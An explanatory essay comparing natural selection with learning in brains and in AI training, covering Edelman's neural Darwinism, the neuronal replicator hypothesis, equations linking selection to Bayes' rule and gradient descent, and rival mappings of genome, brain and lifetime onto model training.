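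The remaining part of Edelman's theory concerns signalling between groups. When a firecracker goes off, the flash and the bang activate different regions of the brain, yet a person perceives one event. Edelman proposed that groups in different maps signal to each other continually, in both directions and along many parallel fibres, a process he called reentry. When the flash and the bang activate two groups at the same time, the connections between them strengthen, and activity in one group later tends to trigger activity in the other. Experiments on cats gave this idea some support. Nerve cells in separate parts of the visual cortex fired in step, about 40 times a second, while the cat watched a moving bar. In related work, the rhythm matched across the two halves of the brain until the experimenters cut the fibres between them.

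These findings are evidence that groups exist and coordinate, but they do not show that the groups got their properties by selection, which is the claim in the title.

### Crick's objection

Francis Crick, who had moved from DNA to neuroscience, reviewed Edelman's book in 1989 under the title "Neuronal Edelmanism". He wrote that he could not find a worthwhile analogy between natural selection and the developing brain, and that Edelman had not presented one. He allowed that one might compare the strengthening of a synapse with the multiplication of an immune cell, but added that in that sense almost every theory of neural networks would be a theory of selection. He criticized the claim about groups more strongly. In Edelman's own simulation, a confused mass of connections turned into fairly distinct groups. Crick suggested calling this "group formation", since the groups had not been there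 to select from.

Later writers usually state Crick's objection as the lack of a replicator. *Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function* (Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands, 2012) gives the full argument, using the biologist John Maynard Smith's definition of units of evolution. Such units must multiply, come in several kinds that each produce their own kind, and sometimes vary when they reproduce. A mule is alive but does not multiply. Fires multiply, but a fire lit from a candle is no different from one lit from a match, so fires never accumulate adaptations. A neuronal group does not meet the first requirement, because a successful group gets stronger but has no offspring. Dropping the demand for exact copies, as Godfrey-Smith and others do for culture, does not solve this problem, because even inexact copying requires offspring.

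Edelman wrote that evolution works by differential reproduction but experience works by "differential amplification", and he thought his critics had misunderstood selection. The evolutionary biologist Richard Michod defended him by drawing a parallel between the two processes. In nature, differences in adaptation lead to differences in reproduction, which change the frequency of genotypes. In the brain, differences in wiring lead to differences in response, which change the probability of responding again. *Function Forms from the Symmetry Between Order and Disorder* answers Crick more simply. It holds that the theory needs no replicator, only a stock of options from which an organism can choose, but that neural Darwinism is then "not itself an evolutionary theory".

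Fernando and colleagues think the two sides meant different things by selection. George Price, a theorist of evolution, had defined it so broadly that it covers any process in which the amounts of things change in a way that depends on their properties. This definition includes neuronal groups, but it also includes Price's own example of turning a radio dial to choose a station. Edelman's theory is therefore selectionist, but anyone who calls it Darwinian on that basis must also call tuning a radio Darwinian.

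### What copying adds

Young brains grow many more synapses than they keep. The French neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux argued that activity stabilises some of these connections and that the rest disappear. This pruning can be very effective, but it can only leave a subset of what had already grown.

An antibody-producing cell whose antibody fits an invader divides many times, and the gene for the binding region mutates far faster in its descendants than other genes do. Descendants that bind more tightly tend to divide again. After several rounds, the body has antibodies that no cell was making when the infection began. This process meets all three of Maynard Smith's requirements within one body and within weeks, although the improved genes die with that body. Edelman modelled his theory on the immune system, but the process his theory describes does not meet all three.

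Cumulative selection can be much more effective than a single round. If the target is one particular string of 20 bits, each 0 or 1, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible strings, so 1,000 random ones include the target about 0.1 per cent of the time. With cumulative selection, we instead make 50 random strings, score each by its number of correct bits, and keep the best, which usually has 14 to 16. We then make 50 copies of it, flipping each bit with a probability of one in twenty, keep the best of the parent and the copies, and repeat. On average the target appears after about five rounds of copying, or some 300 strings in all, and by 1,000 strings success is almost certain.

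This depends on the score giving credit for partial success. If every wrong string scored zero, selection could not favour partly correct strings over others, and 1,000 tries would again succeed about 0.1 per cent of the time.

The example also does not show that a brain would gain anything by copying a good pattern from one place to another. Flipping one random bit of a single string at a time, and undoing the flip unless the score improves, reaches the target in just under 60 tries on average, with no population for a good pattern to spread through. The example does show the value of building on earlier successes, which a brain might do by repeatedly adjusting one set of synapses.

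Replication improves on competition alone only when the problem is hard enough. Fernando and colleagues illustrate this with a team of robots searching for the highest peak in a mountain range. If each climbs alone, many get stuck on foothills. Giving more of the moves to the robots that are already high up is competition without copying. With replication, the high robots call the others over, and the whole team then searches from the best place found so far.

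A test of the idea used a simulated robot that had to steer towards a white triangle and ignore a white rectangle in highly variable lighting. The maximum score was 1, and a random controller averaged about 0.02. Each method had 8 million evaluations. An evolutionary program in which good controllers spread copies across a grid scored 1.00 in all its runs. The same program without the copying, where better controllers received more of the trials, averaged 0.38. Hill-climbers that restarted from random points averaged 0.15 or less. None of the programs recombined controllers, so the gap between 1.00 and 0.38 is a fair measure of how much copying helped on this task.

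The experiment used only one task, which the team picked because its scores were noisy and its good solutions few and far apart. In 1994 a hill-climber beat an evolutionary program on another test problem, which surprised people in the field. The team also says it doesn't believe networks in the brain develop the way its controllers did. The experiment gives a reason to look for copying in brains, but brains may not have such a mechanism even if it would be useful.

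### Do neural patterns replicate?

Chrisantha Fernando and the biologist Eörs Szathmáry think that natural selection might occur in the brain. Neurons do not reproduce, so the two propose, in their neuronal replicator hypothesis, that the brain copies patterns instead. They and a colleague described the first detailed mechanism for this copying in *Copying and Evolution of Neuronal Topology* (2008).

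A pattern of connections between neurons could be copied from one layer, A, to another, B, if parallel fibres link each neuron in A to its counterpart in B. The neurons in B start with only weak connections to each other. When random stimulation makes A's neurons fire, their connections affect the order in which they fire, and the parallel fibres reproduce that order in B. Under a known form of plasticity, a synapse strengthens if the sending cell fires just before the receiving cell and weakens if it fires just after. So if neuron A1 regularly triggers A2, B1 regularly fires just before B2, and the synapse from B1 to B2 strengthens. Layer B ends up with an approximate copy of A's wiring, and the errors in the copy can serve as mutations.

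This is difficult because different wirings can produce the same firing sequences, and the number of possibilities grows with the size of the circuit. In simulations, the team added neurons to correct false guesses and evolved networks of 20 to 30 neurons towards a chosen pattern. A later version did not use the correcting neurons.

Other models copy neural activity instead of wiring. *Novelty and imitation within the brain* distinguishes replicators that copy a sequence of simple states one by one, much as a cell copies DNA, from replicators that copy a whole stored memory at once. Copying activity is attractive partly because it is fast. *Breeding novel solutions in the brain* says that adding or removing synapses takes hours or days, and its model is meant to show that evolution could run much faster. The same paper says "neural Darwinism" is arguably a misnomer, because Edelman's original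 process has a single round of variation and selection.

All of this shows that neurons could copy patterns, but there is little evidence that they do. Fernando and colleagues offer some evidence they call circumstantial: one neuron can acquire another's response to stimuli, and networks grown in a dish can retain the timing of stimulation. In 2012 they wrote that "for the time being we do not know" whether the brain contains units of evolution. A few years later *Neuronal boost to evolutionary dynamics*, which is sympathetic to the hypothesis, still reported no experimental verification of it.

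A more recent candidate comes from the hippocampus, a region important for memory. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) cites a proposal that networks there start with existing patterns of activity, which experience then selects and modifies. That sounds more like Edelman's repertoire than like replication. To support the stronger hypothesis that patterns replicate, an experimenter would need to show that a successful pattern in one circuit causes a similar pattern in another, that accidental differences carry over, and that the copy produces further copies. Theorists also disagree about where selection acts. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025) lists theories that variously apply it to connections, groups of neurons, patterns of activity and single synapses.

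### Whether synaptic change is blind

Besides copying, Darwinian evolution is supposed to involve blind variation, and some learning in the brain may well involve it too. When a pulse reaches a synapse, the synapse sometimes releases its chemical signal and sometimes fails to. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung built a model of learning on this unreliability, in which a reward makes the synapse more likely to repeat what it has just done, whether that was releasing or failing, and a punishment makes it less likely. No synapse has any information about which outcome will bring a reward, yet over many trials the network gradually gets more reward. Campbell would have recognised this as blind variation with selective retention, though nothing in it is copied.

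Dopamine, the brain's best-known reward signal, suits learning by selection. Cells that release it fire more when an outcome is better than expected and less when it is worse. The signal spreads widely and carries little information about which synapses contributed to the outcome, so the brain needs some variation for it to act on.

Other signals are more specific. When the head turns, a reflex turns the eyes the other way to keep the image still. If the image slips across the retina, a signal that depends on the direction of the slip goes to the cerebellum. On the standard account, this signal changes synapses there so that the next movement is more accurate. The correction uses the direction of the error, so it isn't blind by Campbell's definition. Gradient descent isn't blind either, for the same reason. In the one-weight network described earlier, it moves the weight towards the right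 value at the first step, while a blind learner would try the wrong direction about half the time.

Learning by simple association, in which neurons that fire together wire together, is closer to what immunologists call instruction than to selection, because the input itself shapes the synapse and no trial has to succeed or fail. Edelman's theory relies on a good deal of this kind of learning.

Genetic variation is not completely undirected either. Fernando and colleagues describe simulations in which populations faced a series of goals built from the same parts, and random mutations came to produce useful changes more often than one would expect. Even so, the mutations did not respond to what the organism needed at that moment, whereas synaptic changes driven by a directed error signal do.

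Whether to call learning Darwinian therefore depends on what the word is supposed to explain. Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, considers how the brain can have structures for reading when writing is too recent for genes to have adapted to it. If experience kept those structures because of what they did, that may be enough to give them a function, whether or not they left copies. A claim like this requires selection only in the broad sense.

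Moravec's argument requires more, because he presents brains as a continuation of evolution by faster means. The evidence supports "faster" much better than "continuation". Trial and error in the brain resembles natural selection in one respect, which is that consequences determine what lasts. Even that resemblance is weak where an error signal sets the direction of change. And unless someone finds neuronal replicators, a brain has no lineages of successful patterns in which improvements could accumulate, as they do in a lineage of antibody-producing cells. Instead, experience keeps revising a single set of connections.

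## Natural selection and gradient descent compared mathematically

AI training revises a single set of connections, as learning in the brain does. But some of the equations biologists use for natural selection closely resemble equations from machine learning, and people who compare training with evolution often point to this. The same equation can fit two processes that work differently. For example, one formula describes both a weight bouncing on a spring and a current in a radio circuit. How far a conclusion about evolution carries over to AI depends on the assumptions behind the mathematics.

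### Selection and Bayes' rule

The simplest equation for selection is the discrete replicator equation. It gives the share of a population that each variant will have in the next generation:

p′ = p × f / (mean f)

Here p is the variant's current share, f is its fitness, and mean f is the average fitness of the population. Suppose three variants have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and leave 1, 2 and 4 offspring per individual. The mean fitness is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.9. The first variant's share falls to 0.5 / 1.9, or about 0.26, while the others rise to about 0.32 and 0.42. After five generations the fittest variant makes up 95 per cent of the population.

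Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs given evidence, has the same form. Suppose 10, 20 and 40 per cent of the balls in three bags are red. Someone has chosen a bag out of sight, and the chances that it is the first, second or third are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A ball drawn from the chosen bag is red. Bayes' rule multiplies each chance by the probability that the bag would give a red ball, then divides by the weighted average of those probabilities, 0.19. The new chances are 0.26, 0.32 and 0.42, the same as for the three variants.

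Marc Harper and Cosma Shalizi independently noticed the correspondence between Bayes' rule and the replicator equation in 2009, according to *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026). The mathematics better supports describing inference as a kind of evolution than describing evolution as a kind of inference, though some writers have since done the latter, saying that a population learns about its environment as a reasoner learns from evidence. Harper's *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) treats Bayes' rule as a special case of the replicator equation, because a variant's fitness can depend on which other variants are present, whereas the probability of drawing a red ball from a given bag does not depend on what anyone believes about the other bags. Shalizi's *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) likewise shows that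 Bayesian updating follows the replicator equation.

Many other things follow the same formula. If three savings accounts grow at different rates, each account's share of the total changes according to it, but the accounts are not learning about the economy.

The replicator equation also leaves out mutation, so a variant with a share of zero stays at zero, just as a hypothesis with a probability of zero does under Bayes' rule. With mutation added, the equation no longer matches Bayes' rule. *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) compares it instead with a method for tracking things that change between observations. A ship may turn between two radar readings, so the tracker spreads some of the probability to neighbouring positions before using the next reading. Mutation similarly spreads a population over neighbouring variants before selection acts again.

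None of this applies directly to an ordinary training run, which involves one network at a time and so has no population shares to update. A closer comparison needs an equation for averages.

### Lande's equation and correlated traits

The evolutionary biologist Russell Lande described how selection changes the average traits of a population:

Δz = Gβ

In this equation, z lists the averages of traits such as body length and leg length, and Δz is the change in those averages over one generation. β lists the slope of relative fitness against each trait when the other traits stay the same. G is a matrix, or grid of numbers, containing the genetic variance of each trait (how much it varies for inherited reasons) and the covariance of each pair (how much the two vary together).

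The gradient descent rule given earlier, written for many weights at once, is

Δw = −η∇L

where ∇L lists the slopes of the loss and η is the step size. Lande's equation has no minus sign because selection moves up the slope of fitness.

Both rules multiply a slope by something that sets the length of the step. Gradient descent uses a single number, which the developer usually picks, while Lande's equation uses the matrix G, which can also change the step's direction.

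Suppose body length and leg length in a beetle population each have a genetic variance of 1, with a covariance of 0.8, so beetles with genes for long bodies tend to have genes for long legs. Longer bodies help beetles survive, but leg length does not affect survival. In suitable units, the selection gradient β is (1, 0). Average body length then rises by 1 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 1, and average leg length rises by 0.8 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0.8, even though selection does not act on leg length. Gradient descent with a step size of 1 would change only body length.

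Covariance can also slow the response to selection. If longer bodies and shorter legs are equally useful, β is (1, −1). Body length then rises by only 0.2 and leg length falls by the same amount, because few beetles have genes for both long bodies and short legs. If longer bodies and longer legs are equally useful, each trait rises by 1.8, which is nine times as much change from selection of the same strength.

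Something similar happens in neural networks, but in their behaviour rather than their weights. Suppose a network has two weights and two outputs, where the first output equals w₁ and the second equals 0.8w₁ + 0.6w₂. If the loss depends only on the first output, gradient descent changes only w₁. But when w₁ rises by 1, the first output rises by 1 and the second by 0.8, the same figures as for the beetles. Both outputs depend on w₁, much as several traits can depend on the same gene, which is one source of genetic covariance.

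Lande's equation is therefore a useful guide to one feature of AI, that training a network to do one task can change how it does others. To predict which tasks will be affected, and by how much, a developer would still need to know which weights the tasks share.

### Frank's version of the Price equation

George Price, whose definition of selection was broad enough to include tuning a radio, also devised an equation that splits any change in an average into two parts:

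change in average = Cov(w, θ) + E(w Δθ)

Here θ is the value of a trait and w is relative fitness, which is fitness divided by mean fitness. The covariance term is the change caused by some variants leaving more copies than others. The remaining term is the change in the trait from parent to offspring, averaged over the offspring.

Suppose the three variants from the first example are beetles 10, 11 and 12 millimetres long, with an average length of 10.7 millimetres. If offspring match their parents, the new shares raise the average to about 11.16, so selection has added 0.46. If every offspring is instead 0.1 millimetres shorter than its parent, perhaps because food is scarce, the second term is −0.1 and the average rises by only 0.36.

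Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, rewrites this equation to cover machine learning too. Steven Frank is an evolutionary biologist at the University of California, Irvine. His general formula is

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

The force f is usually the slope of performance. The metric M rescales it, as G does in Lande's equation. The bias b covers changes that do not come directly from the slope, such as momentum, which keeps a training run moving in the direction it was already going. The noise ξ averages zero. The table shows how several methods fit these terms. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of training, estimates the slopes at each step from a small random batch of the data. Adam is a popular refinement of it.

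| Process | Force | Metric | Bias | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection on traits | Slope of fitness across the population | Covariances of the traits | Changes between parent and offspring | Chance differences in survival and reproduction |
| Plain gradient descent | Slope of the loss at one point | One step size for every weight | None | None |
| Stochastic gradient descent | Slope averaged over a batch | One step size for every weight | None | The random choice of batch |
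| Newton's method | Slope of the loss at one point | The inverse of the curvature | None | None |
| Adam | Slope averaged over a batch | A separate scale for each weight | Momentum | The random choice of batch |

Newton's method divides the slope by the curvature, which is the rate at which the slope itself changes. In the one-weight network described earlier, w started at 1, where the slope was −16, and the best value was 3. The curvature there is 8, so Newton's method moves w by 16 / 8 = 2 and reaches the answer in one step. Frank points out that Lande's equation has the same structure, since a large variance lets a trait move far and a small one keeps it close. (He uses the covariances of the traits themselves, not only their genetic part.)

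A programmer can choose a metric that suits the problem, but in evolution the matrix depends on whatever variation the population has, which may include none in the most useful direction.

Frank describes his formula as "not an empirical hypothesis". It divides any change into parts, and no observation could contradict it. That makes it useful for comparing algorithms, but it cannot show that AI will keep evolving as organisms do, because it would hold whether or not AI did.

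To move from populations to single networks, Frank lets the population shrink towards a single point. Its variances then approach zero, and he replaces them with a metric from another source, such as the curvature. This is mathematically sound because the formula needs only the values of its terms, wherever they come from. But it hides a large difference between the two processes. Selection cannot act on a population of identical beetles until mutation supplies some variation, while a single neural network can learn from its first batch of data.

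### When trial and error follows the slope

*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) proves a stronger result for networks that change by random mutation. It shows that a simple version of this process approximates gradient descent. The procedure repeatedly mutates a single network by adding a small random number, positive or negative, to every weight. If the loss does not rise, the mutation is kept. If the loss rises by an amount ΔU, the mutation is kept with probability e^(−βΔU), and otherwise the old weights are restored. Here β sets how strictly the procedure rejects bad mutations, and is not the same as Lande's β.

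The slope appears because mutations that lower the loss survive more often. Suppose a network has two weights and only the first affects the loss. Among the surviving mutations, the second weight has gone up about as often as down, so its changes cancel on average. The first weight has more often moved in the direction that lowers the loss. As the mutations become very small, the average path over many runs approaches that of gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2, where σ is the typical size of the change to a weight.

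If the procedure rejects every mutation that raises the loss, the parameters still move, on average, in the direction of steepest descent, but their speed no longer depends on how steep the slope is. This corresponds to a variant of gradient descent in which every step has the same length.

The team tested the strict rule on a network with 90 weights learning a sine curve. Individual runs wandered around the path of gradient descent, but the average of 1,000 runs stayed close to it. In a deeper network with 7,489 parameters, the average of 100 runs was almost the same network gradient descent produced. The match got worse as the mutations got larger. Under the more tolerant rule, single runs looked very little like gradient descent, but their average resembled it.

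The need for averaging matters because evolution on Earth has happened only once, and any given training run also happens only once. In the larger network, an accepted mutation is about 87σ long but on average moves the weights only about 0.8σ straight downhill, so nearly all of its movement is sideways. As the number of weights grows, mutations have to become smaller to keep the sideways movement from doing harm, and progress slows.

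Whitelam and colleagues also used the simplest case they could, a network with no offspring or competitors. They note that more complicated schemes, such as moves that involve a whole population, do not reduce to simple gradient descent.

A similar argument starts from biology. Suppose a parent has two offspring, an exact clone and a mutant, and only one survives to become the next parent, with the fitter one more likely to survive. The genome is a fixed-length list of numbers that can take any value. Mutations are extremely small and equally likely in every direction, and offspring inherit genes from only one parent. Fitness depends only on the genome, by a rule that never changes. Then, on average, each successful mutation changes the genome in the direction that increases fitness fastest.

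The argument extends to larger populations if each mutation either spreads to every member or disappears before the next one arises. It also works with many mutations at once if genes mix freely through the whole population and each mutation is too small to alter the effects of the others. With free mixing, one species cannot split into two. No natural population meets all of the argument's conditions. DNA, for example, is a sequence written in four letters, not a list of numbers that can change by any amount.

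The shared direction of natural selection and gradient descent is also less surprising than it sounds. Very close to any point, a smooth surface is nearly a tilted plane. If mutations favour no direction, only the slope makes one direction better than another, so almost any procedure that tries small changes and tends to keep the better ones will move along the slope on average.

A further problem with the claim that selection is *equivalent* to stochastic gradient descent is that the two have different kinds of noise. Suppose half the examples in a dataset push two weights up by the same amount, and the other half push both down by that amount. The pushes cancel over the whole dataset, but with one example per batch, stochastic gradient descent still moves the weights at every step, and always together. Random mutation moves them independently, so one often rises while the other falls.

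A defender of the equivalence can reply that environments vary too. If wet years favour two traits and dry years favour their opposites, selection will also push both traits in the same direction each year. This reply is fair, but it adds an assumption that the original argument did not include. The noise from batches also matters in training. Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, credit it with helping networks to generalise, or do well on data they have not seen. They also identify a class of evolutionary algorithms that is equivalent to stochastic gradient descent in certain settings, but the fact that people can design such algorithms does not mean that evolution in nature matches training.

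### Evolution as a kind of learning

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked what evolution could achieve in a realistic amount of time. In his 2009 theory of evolvability, an organism has a rule for responding to its circumstances, and some ideal rule would give the best response in each case. Mutation produces slightly different rules, and selection keeps those that do better on average. Valiant calls a type of rule evolvable only if a population can get close to the ideal without the number of generations or the population size growing explosively as the problem gets larger.

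Selection in this model depends only on an organism's overall performance, not on which of its responses were wrong, so some rules are out of reach. Suppose an organism has 20 yes-or-no sensors, and the best rule is to act when an odd number of a certain ten say yes. If all sensor readings are equally likely, an odd-number rule that uses any other set of sensors is right exactly half the time, even if it includes nine of the correct ten. Selection therefore can't favor rules that are closer to the right one, as in the earlier example of a 20-bit string whose wrong versions all scored zero. Someone who could look at individual cases could work out the right sensors by algebra.

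This separates evolution from some kinds of learning, but not cleanly from gradient descent. Ordinary networks trained by gradient descent usually fail on large problems of this type too, because the gradient contains almost no information about which sensors matter.

Valiant's theory assumes a fixed ideal and organisms that do not affect one another's success. *Evolving a Vector Space with any Generating Set* (2017) calls the model an excellent candidate for formalising how populations adapt as conditions change, but says earlier work on it had not met many of the requirements for this or produced an algorithm that people could readily use.

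In *Towards a Theory of Evolution as Multilevel Learning* (2021), Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues, including the biologist Eugene Koonin, propose that all evolution is learning, possibly including physical processes since the Big Bang. The first of their seven principles is that every evolving system has a loss function that evolution reduces. According to the others, these systems have variables that change at widely separated speeds, and the slower variables absorb information from the faster ones and use it to make predictions. Systems can also add useful variables, drop harmful ones and replicate their parts.

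The team distinguishes at least three speeds of change in living things. The environment changes fastest, the organism's body and behaviour more slowly, and its genes most slowly. They argue that in a complex learning system the slowest variables become digital and start to replicate, and that natural selection follows. Learning therefore precedes replication, whereas most accounts start with replication and derive adaptation from it. Starting with learning would help to explain how accurate replication began, since the machinery that copies DNA accurately is itself a product of evolution.

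The team assumes the loss function instead of deriving it. They acknowledge treating the survival of any system as the solution to a learning problem, and they defend the first principle as a useful starting point. They also count both stochastic gradient descent and genetic algorithms as forms of selection. AI and life fit easily into one series only because this definition already includes both.

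In some simple cases, evolution does not reduce any loss. Suppose three variants compete as in rock, paper, scissors, so that each does well against one rival and badly against the other. When rock is common, paper spreads, then scissors, then rock again. In the standard model of this game, the variants' shares of the population cycle back to their starting values. Any loss calculated from those shares must also return to its starting value, so it cannot fall throughout the cycle.

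### Where the comparison breaks down

The main practical difference between training and evolution is how much information each step uses. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute slopes, works backwards from the error and finds a separate slope for every weight in a single pass. Finding the same slopes by changing one weight at a time and measuring the loss would take 7,490 measurements for the larger network in Whitelam and colleagues' tests. An organism's number of offspring, by contrast, is a single figure for its whole genome, so a gene for poor eyesight can spread for a while if the animals that carry it also happen to have a gene for strong immunity.

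Recombination reduces this problem. It puts each gene into many different combinations over the generations, so selection can act on the gene's average effect. It can also bring together two useful mutations that arose in different animals. Plain gradient descent trains only one network, so it has nothing to recombine, and it does not need recombination to separate good changes from bad.

Populations can also split. On an island where large beaks suit hard seeds, small beaks suit soft ones, and medium beaks are bad at both, a bird population may divide into two groups that stop interbreeding. The average beak would still be medium-sized, so an equation for the average would describe a beak that few birds have. A network at a similar point in training moves toward only one of two solutions, so a developer who wants both has to run the training twice.

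Chance also affects natural selection and gradient descent differently. Suppose one brown beetle appears in a large population of green ones. It leaves on average 1.1 surviving offspring, all brown, while green beetles leave on average 1. If the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution, the brown line dies out about 82 per cent of the time despite its advantage. The replicator equation leaves out this risk because it treats each type's share of the population as exact. Changes that make no difference to fitness can also spread through a population by luck, which biologists call random drift. In plain stochastic gradient descent, a weight that has no effect on the loss has a slope of zero in every batch, so it stays at its starting value.

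Finally, fitness often depends on rivals. If a population has too few males, parents who produce sons tend to have more grandchildren, and the advantage disappears as males become more common. A network's loss on a fixed set of text does not change when other networks improve. In some training, though, performance does depend on opponents, such as when a game-playing program practises against copies of itself that get stronger as it does. The success of an AI product might also depend on its rivals, but that competition would be among finished models, and the equations for a single training run do not describe it.

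### Training by evolution strategies

Some developers train networks with methods based on evolution. Evolution strategies start from one list of weights, try many slightly altered versions, and move the list towards the versions that scored best. They do not compute slopes, so they can be used when a program can only be tested as a whole. Whitelam and colleagues cite work in which such methods competed with gradient-based ones on difficult reinforcement-learning tasks.

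In the one-weight network, trying w = 1.1 gives a loss of 14.44 and w = 0.9 gives 17.64. The difference of −3.2, divided by the distance of 0.2, is −16, the same slope that calculus gave. With many weights, random trials give only a rough estimate, which improves with more trials. The number of trials needed depends on how many directions affect the loss, which may be far fewer than the number of weights, particularly when a developer is fine-tuning a model that already works well.

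Frank describes a well-known version called CMA-ES, which also adjusts where it searches. It draws trial weights from a bell-shaped distribution around the current ones and scores them. It then moves the centre towards the best ones and reshapes the distribution, so that later trials spread further in directions where the surface is fairly straight and less where it curves sharply. The distribution resembles G in Lande's equation, but in nature strong selection tends to use up variation in exactly the direction where it is most useful, and mutation may take a long time to restore it. CMA-ES is designed to keep enough variation to go on searching.

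Despite the name, evolution strategies of this kind are closer to gradient descent than to natural selection. The program uses the trial versions to estimate which way to move the centre, then discards them, so none of them leaves a line of descendants that could diverge from the others or compete with them. Switching from backpropagation to an evolution strategy changes how training estimates the slope, but does not make the model a member of an evolving population.

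Evolution can also produce gradient descent, even if the two processes are not alike. Shen (2025), in *Gradient Descent Emerges via Natural Selection*, used a program that breeds mathematical formulas and selects among them. The formulas replaced the gradients used to train neural networks, and the successful ones came to approximate real gradients closely enough for the networks to learn. Shen was testing a suggestion, from an article co-written by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, that genes may have evolved to give brains a way of approximating gradients. The experiment shows that selection can build a learning rule of this kind, but not that brains use one. If selection did build one in animals, gradient descent would correspond to the learning a brain does during its life, not to the evolution that produced the brain.

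## What corresponds to the genome, the brain and a lifetime?

An animal inherits its DNA and stores what it learns in its synapses, but an AI system has no such obvious division between what it inherits and what it learns. Its code, weights, training run and conversations with users could each correspond to something in biology, and writers who match them differently reach different conclusions about AI.

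The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed one mapping before anyone had trained a neural network on a computer. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) suggested that programmers should imitate a child's mind and then educate it, instead of imitating an adult's. Turing supposed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". If so, the child machine would be easy to program, and teaching it would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

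Turing thought programmers were unlikely to get the child machine right at the first attempt, so they would have to teach one, see how well it learned, and then try another. He compared this search to evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes to that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped the search would be faster than evolution because variation would not be blind, since an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that would correct it. Education happens within the life of one machine, so it is not part of evolution in this scheme.

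### Three rival mappings

Most disagreement today is about pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. Shorter training phases follow, often using reinforcement learning. Developers then release the model, and its weights normally stay fixed while people use it.

| Mapping | Counterpart of evolution | Counterpart of the genome | Counterpart of a lifetime |
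|---|---|---|---|
| Training as evolution | The training run | Disputed: the weights are the nearest candidate, but they also correspond to the brain | The use of the trained model |
| Training as a lifetime | Researchers' choices of architecture, loss and learning rule | The code | The training run |
| Pretraining as evolution | Pretraining | The weights at the end of pretraining | Learning within a conversation |

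Writers on AI safety have often compared training with evolution. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes sets out the comparison in order to reject it in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do all the intellectual work humans can). In this comparison, an outer algorithm such as gradient descent searches for an inner algorithm, the trained model, much as natural selection produced the algorithms that human brains run. Byrnes argues that the analogy holds only if the outer algorithm does most of the designing, leaving people puzzled about how the inner one works. The inner algorithm must also be intelligent without further help from the outer one, just as a person can answer a hard question without further evolution.

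Byrnes doubts that people will build AGI this way. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds, but they did not breed aircraft over many generations. Researchers likewise invented the well-known learning algorithms themselves. He argues that automated search works best on programs that take little computation to run and are too complicated for people to design, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can occupy a supercomputer for weeks but rest on fairly simple principles.

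He prefers to compare the genome with a repository of code, lifetime learning with training, and an adult's way of thinking with the trained system. Engineers then take the place of evolution, as in Turing's scheme. CuriousApe11 (2023) made nearly the same comparison in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, a question on the forum LessWrong. Natural selection shaped the brain's architecture, its starting state and the rules by which its synapses change. An AI developer chooses counterparts of all three, for example a transformer, random initial weights and gradient descent.

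Replying to CuriousApe11, Byrnes agreed but pointed to an opposing school, including the psychologists Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, that gives lifetime learning a smaller role. If genes specify much of what an adult can do, evolution did much of what training does for an AI, whereas if they mostly specify a way of learning, it did what the engineers do. Another reply in the same discussion compared culture with the process that generates the training data.

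Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, compares evolution with pretraining. In October 2025 he told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that a newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, too soon to have learned how by trial and error. Animals are born with a great deal built in. Developers can't practically rerun the evolution that put it there, but they can give a network a useful starting point by training it to imitate documents from the internet. Karpathy therefore called pretraining "crappy evolution". In an essay reposted by MarketNews, he added that setting billions of parameters requires a rich source of information, such as internet text.

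Patel objected that a model's weights are like a brain, which a sperm and an egg do not contain. The brain has to grow, and the genome is too small to list its synapses. On this view, evolution found an algorithm for acquiring knowledge, while pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy agreed that the genome must encode learning algorithms, but replied that during pretraining the network both picks up facts and forms internal circuits that let it solve problems and learn from what a user has just written.

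This second kind of learning, which uses text in the conversation and doesn't change the weights, is called in-context learning. For example, a user might give a model the pairs 1 and 5, 2 and 8, and 3 and 11, then ask what goes with 4. A model that has never seen this list can still work out the rule and answer 14. Patel compared in-context learning with an animal's lifetime learning, because in both cases a slow outer process produces a faster inner one. Karpathy thought the inner process might resemble gradient descent. He recalled a study in which networks learned in context to fit lines to pairs of numbers, and their weights appeared to carry out something similar to gradient descent.

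However, a model stores far less information per token in its weights than in the intermediate results it keeps during a conversation. Patel calculated that a 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 holds about 0.07 bits in its weights for each of its 15 trillion training tokens. During a conversation, it stores about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results per token, about 35 million times as much. Karpathy compared the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago and the stored results to working memory. Working memory is a poor counterpart of a lifetime, because a person who formed no lasting memories would have to start again after every conversation.

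Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, doubts that pretraining has any human analogue. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that it resembles both evolution and a person's first 15 years or so, and "tries to play the role of both". But a 15-year-old has seen only a tiny fraction of the data a model is trained on, and knows much less than the model but understands it more deeply. A child who hears or reads 20,000 words a day would take in about 110 million words by 15, and the text used to train Llama 3 was about 100,000 times longer. This comparison leaves out everything the child sees and touches, but Turing's expectation that a machine's education would take about as much work as a child's has not held for language models.

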